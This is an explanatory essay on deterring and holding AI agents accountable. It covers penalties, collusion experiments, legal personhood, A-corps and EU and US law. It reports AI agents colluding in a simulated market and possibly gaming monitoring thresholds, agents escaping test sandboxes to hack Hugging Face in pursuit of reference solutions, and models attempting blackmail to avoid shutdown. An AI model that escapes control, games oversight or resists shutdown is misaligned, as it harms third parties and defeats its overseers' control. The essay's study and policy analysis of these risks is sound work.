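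The penalty existed only in the prompt, and Keeling and colleagues warn strongly against concluding that the models can feel pain. The models may have learned from human writing how much people will give up to avoid pain, and acted accordingly. Safety training may also explain why some of them avoided pain no matter what they had to give up. For deterrence, the cause matters less than the fact that the penalty made some models abandon the goal they had been told to pursue. But a threat that works by resembling something people dread is likely to be unreliable. The same threat affected one model at every level, another only above a threshold and a third not at all, and a small change in wording reversed the effect.

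In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested some users' belief that threats make models work better. They gave models difficult multiple-choice questions and added threats or offers of a tip to the prompts. On average, neither made a significant difference to how many questions the models got right. Performance on individual questions sometimes rose or fell a lot, but in ways that would be hard to predict.

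This result doesn't conflict with the pain game, because a threat can only influence a choice that an agent is able to make. A model that doesn't know the answer to a physics question can't produce it to escape a penalty, just as a fine would not help the delivery robot see a pedestrian its sensors had missed. To find out whether threats deter a model, researchers have to attach a penalty to something it would otherwise do.

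### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test of this kind, in which language models ran two firms and repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. The more the firms produced in total, the lower the price. Firms in this position can make more money if each makes one product and leaves the other to its rival. Earlier experiments had found that language models learn to divide a market this way even when they can't communicate and nobody has suggested it.

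The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using either two copies of the same model or two different models. They ran three arrangements 90 times each. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to each firm's prompt. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and imposed penalties according to a published schedule. The penalties started with a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

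The condition for deterrence is the same as the delivery robot's:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Setting fines as a share of profit partly avoids the problem of not knowing what a breach is worth to the agent, because a firm that gains more pays more.

The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each run with what two firms would do if each chose its best response to the other.

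| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made hardly any difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The delivery robot was in much the same position as the firms with the written ban, because the rule was in its map but breaking it brought no penalty that affected its planner's choices.

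The program imposed 427 fines and 303 warnings, so the penalties did not work by threat alone. 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the first usually took effect around the fifth round. So most of these firms broke the rule first and improved after the program responded, which looks more like learning from penalties than obeying in anticipation of them. But the models' own settings did not change during the game. They read notices about their status and kept notes on their plans, so they must have taken account of the penalties by reading about them.

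Those notices make the result harder to interpret. Each firm learned from them what the program was monitoring, whether it was under review and how it could recover its standing. The firms with the written ban got none of this, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than the fines. The program also looked for collusion using some of the same measures of market structure that the researchers used to evaluate the program. A firm could have learned to keep those measures low while still cooperating with its rival in other ways, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

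Even so, this is probably the best evidence that penalties can change what capable AI systems do when a plain instruction does not. The gap between the last two columns is large, and it appeared with models from three companies. But the evidence comes from a simple market with two firms, where the program could monitor every decision and collect every fine. A town could rarely monitor and fine its delivery robots so thoroughly.

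### Whether the response to penalties can last

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that engineers can easily make an AI system respond to incentives. They object that engineers can make it stop responding just as easily. Their argument concerns government offices, which rely on officials who care about their jobs, their freedom and their reputations:

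1. Holding an agent responsible through rewards and penalties requires that it can be relied on to respond to them.
2. People's aversion to losing their liberty, status or health is permanent and part of their nature.
3. An AI system's aversion to a penalty is an option in a program, which developers, operators or hostile hackers can add or delete at will.
4. An AI system therefore can't be relied on to respond to penalties.
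5. So AI systems should not have a place in such a system of responsibility, and people should remain responsible for what they do.

Schmitz and Bryson think it is a mistake to expect an AI system to fear deletion because other systems have been deleted. The system need not have a variable that increases its fear or watchfulness, and it need not identify with the deleted systems. They also argue that whether machines are conscious or feel pain is not the main issue, although they think people respond to penalties partly because they can suffer.

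The warning about fear is correct, since scrapping another robot in front of the delivery robot would not by itself change anything in the delivery robot. But the delivery robot wouldn't need to identify with the other robot to learn from its example. It would be enough for it to expect the same treatment and care about future deliveries, though a person watching couldn't easily tell whether it did either.

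The third premise is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on penalties. The fines in the simulated market worked because the models had instructions to make a profit. If a firm's owner had told its model to maximise the firm's share of one market at any cost, the same fines might have had little effect. Keeling and colleagues' results also suggest that training can make a model avoid a penalty at every level or ignore it, and a company can change that training in the model's next version.

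People's responses to penalties aren't fully reliable either. The psychopaths in Lykken's study learned to avoid shocks less well than other people did, and drink or anger can make anyone forget a penalty for a while. The law can still rely on penalties because most people respond strongly enough most of the time. A robot's response might be more consistent while it lasted, since the robot would make the same calculation before every trip. More important, though, is that the robot or someone else might be able to remove that response overnight, while a person can't stop minding prison by choice or be made to stop that quickly.

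Penalties for machines may still be useful. Engineers could lock the part of the software that counts fines, and an inspector could test from time to time whether the robot still chose the street when the fine was 60 and the arcade when it was 40. These precautions would have to restrain the people who control the robot, because they can change how it responds. An operator who found that the fine made its robots too slow could lower the weight they gave it, and the robots would start using the arcade again.

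## Holding machines and their makers to account in law and practice

A company that can stop its robots from responding to fines should be held accountable for how it uses that power. Governments faced a larger version of this problem in 2026, when AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation. Officials have mostly pursued the company that built the agents, and the company has dealt with the agents itself.

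### Who answered for the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents got out of the test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general puts the number of agents at about 700, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. They believe the system was looking there for the test's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

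If the investigators are right, the agents, much like the delivery robot in the arcade, found a quicker way to a goal people had set, through a place they were not allowed to go.

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI restricted access to the research model involved. In August, OpenAI also described more isolated test environments, less internet access, closer monitoring and tighter control over its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Axios reported that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, another agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Later that month, the Associated Press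 reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

These measures constrain the agents, but none works by making an agent expect a penalty. A pause may even delay correction, since engineers usually correct a model by training it further.

Several authorities sought answers from the company itself. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). A group of state attorneys general demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face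 incident*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

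The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted all 17,600 recorded actions, each defendant would owe $44 million. The state also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these could matter more than the penalties.

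An OpenAI agent also entered Australian government websites in June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox that staff checked once a day. These details come from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. OpenAI's staff used AI to draft parts of the email, though people checked and sent it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI's response had not been good enough.

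The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies, with legislation due to reach parliament in 2027.

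In both cases the agents' records served as evidence, much as the delivery robot's route log might for an engineer, but people gave the explanations and the apology.

### Measures against the machine

The table lists what a town or an operator could do to the delivery robot itself, what each measure would involve, and whether it would work by deterrence, constraint or correction.

| Measure | What happens to the delivery robot | How it works |
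|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and permissions | The arcade gate stays shut for it, or its software rejects any route through the arcade | Constrains |
| Suspension | It spends a week in the depot | Constrains for a week, and deters if the robot can foresee the week and counts lost deliveries as a loss |
| Retraining | Engineers make it give more weight to bans and to people | Corrects |
| Deletion | The operator erases its software | Constrains permanently if no copy survives, and deters only an agent whose goals require it to keep running |
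| Deposit | The town takes money from an account that pays for the robot's electricity and repairs | Deters if the robot's goals depend on the money, and constrains once the account is empty |
| Registration | It gets a number that links it to its operator and its past offences | Does none of these by itself but helps the town apply the other measures, and withdrawing it constrains |

Constraint is usually the sensible first choice, because a locked gate works whatever the robot's goals are. But somebody has to foresee what to block, and the agents in OpenAI's test got past the limits people had set. A deposit could add some protection because it attaches a cost to harm that nobody thought to prevent. It also provides some money for the victim, which taking the robot out of service for a week does not.

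The size of the deposit matters. Suppose the operator keeps £5,000 in an account for each robot, and the robot plans its trips to keep costs down. The shortcut through the arcade saves £100 a trip but has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking someone's arm, which would cost that person £20,000. The expected harm is £200 a trip, but the robot can lose only what is in its account, so its expected loss is £50. The robot will therefore take the shortcut, even though the expected harm is twice the saving.

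A deposit of £20,000 would solve the problem in this example. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the victim was paid, but it would influence the robot only if the premium rose after an accident and the robot's planner took that into account.

### Copies and new names

Suppose the town suspends robot 12, and the operator loads its software and memory into robot 40. The next morning, robot 40 goes through the arcade. The suspension stopped only robot 12's body, and the planner that chose the route is still running. If the town gives a warning for a first offence and a fine for a second, robot 40 will get only a warning, because it has a new number.

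This also undermines deterrence. The threat of deleting one copy does not deter a planner whose only goal is to maximize the number of parcels the fleet delivers, because another copy can take over its round. The 700 agents at Hugging Face raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a company can stop them and then start more from the same model. Restricting access to the model is therefore more effective than deleting individual agents.

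*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be even to identify which agent did something. In a story set in 2030, you ask an AI agent to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AIs. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. One set of AIs no longer exists, the others insist that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change. It is unclear whether the original agent and its copies count as one wrongdoer or eighteen.

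Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human in charge of it. For the delivery robot, a number plate and a register of operators might be enough. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as something that lasts over time and has consistent goals. The town needs thick identity to deter the robot, because a penalty that falls on some other agent gives the robot no reason to change its route.

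Thin identity would usually be enough to compensate the pedestrian and make the operator more careful. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need more as agents work for longer periods with less supervision. An operator can't prevent a decision it never hears about, and an agent may have no reason to mention it. That seems plausible, but the 2026 cases only weakly support it. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were getting out, so better supervision might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

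### Arresting a ship

One way to give a machine an identity in law is to treat it as a legal person, an entity that can have its own rights and duties. Companies already have this status. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that we can give an AI some of these rights and duties without first discovering whether it really is a person. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities put together to solve practical problems. A community could therefore give an AI only some of them, for example by making it open to sanctions without letting it vote.

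Their model is the law of the sea. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. A court can therefore arrest the ship and let the injured party sue it, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. If the owner doesn't come forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay it.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms somebody, there may be no human to sue. A court could instead seize the AI's money or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the AI would need what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable point where people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. The address might be an entry in an official register, or a cryptographic identifier that only the holder of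 a secret key can use.

The comparison with ships is useful but limited, because software can be copied. When a court arrests a ship, the owner loses the use of it, but an identical copy of seized software may still be running in another country. Seizing money is more promising, because the same money can't be spent in two places.

We can also learn little about blame from ship arrest, because the court is seeking payment and does not reproach the ship. Leibo and colleagues would probably not accept that there is a further question about what the AI deserves, since they hold that communities confer both moral and legal personhood. But it isn't clear how their view would make sense of a person's objection that a sanction is undeserved even though everyone around him finds it useful.

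Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make personhood depend on what an AI is like. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person needs a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that an AI could have both abilities without feeling anything, though they don't think present systems have them. To count as a person, an AI would also have to persist over time, because people exercise these abilities over a whole life.

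They warn against simply giving such an AI the rights and duties of human persons. AIs would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing and why they cooperate. These differences matter for sanctions such as prison. Four years in prison takes a large part of a person's life, but a program paused for four years might continue from where it stopped.

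### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate identifying the company. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to order computer time but not to take out a loan.

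This would provide thin identity directly, because the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. Those owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The argument that A-corps would also provide thick identity is less direct:

1. AI agents need resources for almost any goal, above all computing power.
2. They would hold and use these resources through A-corps.
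3. An AI that manages an A-corp would risk losing its resources if it shared control with AIs that had different goals. It would therefore choose and check its subordinates carefully.
4. A-corps that did this badly would waste their resources and eventually fail.
5. The survivors would each act like a single agent with consistent goals.
6. Paying damages would leave such an agent with fewer resources for its goals, so it would take precautions against causing harm.

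The A-corp is a clever answer to the problem of copying. If the delivery robot's planner belonged to one, somebody could copy it a thousand times and there would still be only one bank account. Only a copy with the certificate could spend the money, and it would put that money at risk whenever it broke the law.

The second step is the most doubtful. An agent needs a certificate to make a contract, but it can commit a crime without one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need legal recognition, and an agent that can break into a computer may be able to use that computer's power without paying. Arbel and colleagues do not expect companies to adopt A-corps widely unless the law requires them to. Even a legal requirement would work only if the firms that supply computing power checked certificates and agents couldn't get computing power any other way.

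The fourth step would also take time, and an A-corp with badly chosen subordinates might hurt many people before it went bankrupt. Competition removes A-corps that lose money, so it reliably removes those that do harm only if courts usually detect the harm and make the A-corp pay for it in full.

The proposal could be criticized as anthropomorphism, or treating software as though it had a human mind. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that the law does not regard AI agents as self-conscious bearers of rights or responsibilities, so its main task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that their reasoning is purely practical. They claim that AIs make their own decisions in pursuit of goals, and that competent agents will avoid an act if the sanction for it would set those goals back. They do not claim that AIs are conscious or can feel. The law already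 uses incentives to influence companies, which have no human mind either.

This is a good reply to the objection that the A-corp assumes feelings. A critic could still say that "their own goals" attributes too much to systems that follow prompts. In the simulated market, the models pursued profit because the researchers had told them to. Fines still reduced collusion, so a goal that somebody else supplied may be enough for deterrence. But whoever supplied the goal can usually change it, and the A-corp does not solve that problem.

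### Giving a machine something to lose

Goldstein and Salib had already argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving advanced AIs some legal rights might make people safer. They were thinking of future AIs whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law, people may switch off or retrain such an AI whenever they like, and it owns nothing that a court could take away. It therefore has little reason to obey the law, and each side has a reason to attack first.

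The invented numbers below show this kind of conflict. The first number in each cell is how well people do, and the second is how well the AI does.

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace too. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

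Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them, which would let humans and AIs trade. Suppose trade is worth an extra 4 to each side, so that peace now gives each of them 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so each side does better by keeping the peace as long as the other does. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore helps only if the two sides trust each other enough to begin. A series of small deals might build that trust.

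The same idea applies to ordinary penalties. If the operator deletes any robot that breaks a rule, a robot that has just knocked someone down can't make its position worse by driving away. If the robot had savings it needed for its goals, the town could take some of those savings for the collision and more for leaving the scene.

This works only for an agent that has lasting goals and can use property to pursue them. The delivery robot doesn't want savings, so engineers would have to give it a reason to want them before anyone could threaten to take them away. That might be unwise, because an agent with money can buy computing power and influence, and would have more reason to hide what it had done. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Trade would also be less useful against an AI so powerful that people had nothing left to offer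 it.

### Shielding the people behind the machine

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against legal personhood for machines in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They worry that people would use robot persons as liability shields. A company could arrange for its robot to be legally responsible for harm, so an injured person would have to sue the robot, which would have little money. The company would keep the profits from the robot's work and have less reason to make it safe.

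Other legal persons have left creditors unpaid in this way. In the 1980s a group of governments supported the price of tin through the International Tin Council, a body with its own legal personality. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing very large sums to banks and metal dealers. In 1989 the House of Lords decided that the creditors could not recover the debts from the governments that had set it up.

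The A-corp's human owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For any other harm, the victim might have only the A-corp's assets to claim against. If those assets were too small, the A-corp would have the same reason to take excessive risks as the robot with the £5,000 deposit. Legislators could require a minimum level of capital or insurance. They could also make the A-corp liable in addition to the maker. These precautions make the objection much weaker, but companies would have a strong interest in lobbying against them.

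The people behind a machine can use it as an excuse even if it is not a legal person. When California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. That is only an allegation, but if the public blames the agents, people may ask fewer questions about who decided to test them with reduced safeguards.

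In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch focus on cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human behind it is guilty of a crime. They do not think criminally punishing the AI is conceptually impossible. Punishment might reassure victims that society condemns the harm, and the prospect of losing an expensive system could make developers and owners more careful. Abbott and Sarch compare it with punishing companies, which also lack feelings of their own.

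But they conclude that the drawbacks of punishing an AI probably outweigh the benefits. The law might have to treat the AI as a person, which could lead to demands for further rights. Condemning a machine that isn't really guilty could also weaken the meaning of a conviction. Legislators could instead take the less drastic step of extending the duties of the people around the machine. They could create new offences for careless design, testing or use of AI, and require somebody to accept responsibility for each system in advance. Civil courts could deal with compensation.

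Australia is considering something similar. Its review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI model does harm and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The company would be punishable for its own omission, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show what the model knew or wanted.

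This alternative seems better than convicting a machine, at least while there is a company to prosecute. It does not cover accidents that no reasonable step would have prevented, where perhaps nobody deserves punishment but the victim still needs compensation. It also does not cover Leibo and colleagues' ownerless AI, for which seizing assets would be more useful than a trial.

### What the law says now

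In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and registration numbers. Another option, in paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, was that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not propose it. In a resolution of October 2020, the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

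The European Union has instead extended manufacturers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the person shows that it is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

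If the delivery robot were new and the accident happened in an EU country, the pedestrian could therefore claim against the manufacturer without showing what the robot knew. A court deciding whether the robot was defective would consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it left the factory. The manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that the defect appeared later, if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. This partly closes the gap that Matthias described, but only for compensation. The directive provides compensation only for natural persons (human beings), so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

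California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or say that somebody else was partly at fault. The delivery robot's operator therefore can't defeat the pedestrian's claim just by saying that the robot chose its own route, but the law doesn't make the operator liable for every accident.

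Some American states have ruled out personhood for machines. Idaho did so in 2022 in a law that also covers animals and the natural environment. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property or managing companies.

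These measures protect people against liability shields, but they would also make some of the experiments in this section difficult. An A-corp could not operate as its inventors intend under the Ohio bill, because an AI would manage it. In Utah, its supporters would have to persuade a court that the legal person was the company, not the software running it. The town with the delivery robot would have fewer problems, because it could still require the operator to register the robot, pay a deposit and keep it out of the arcade without the robot being a person.
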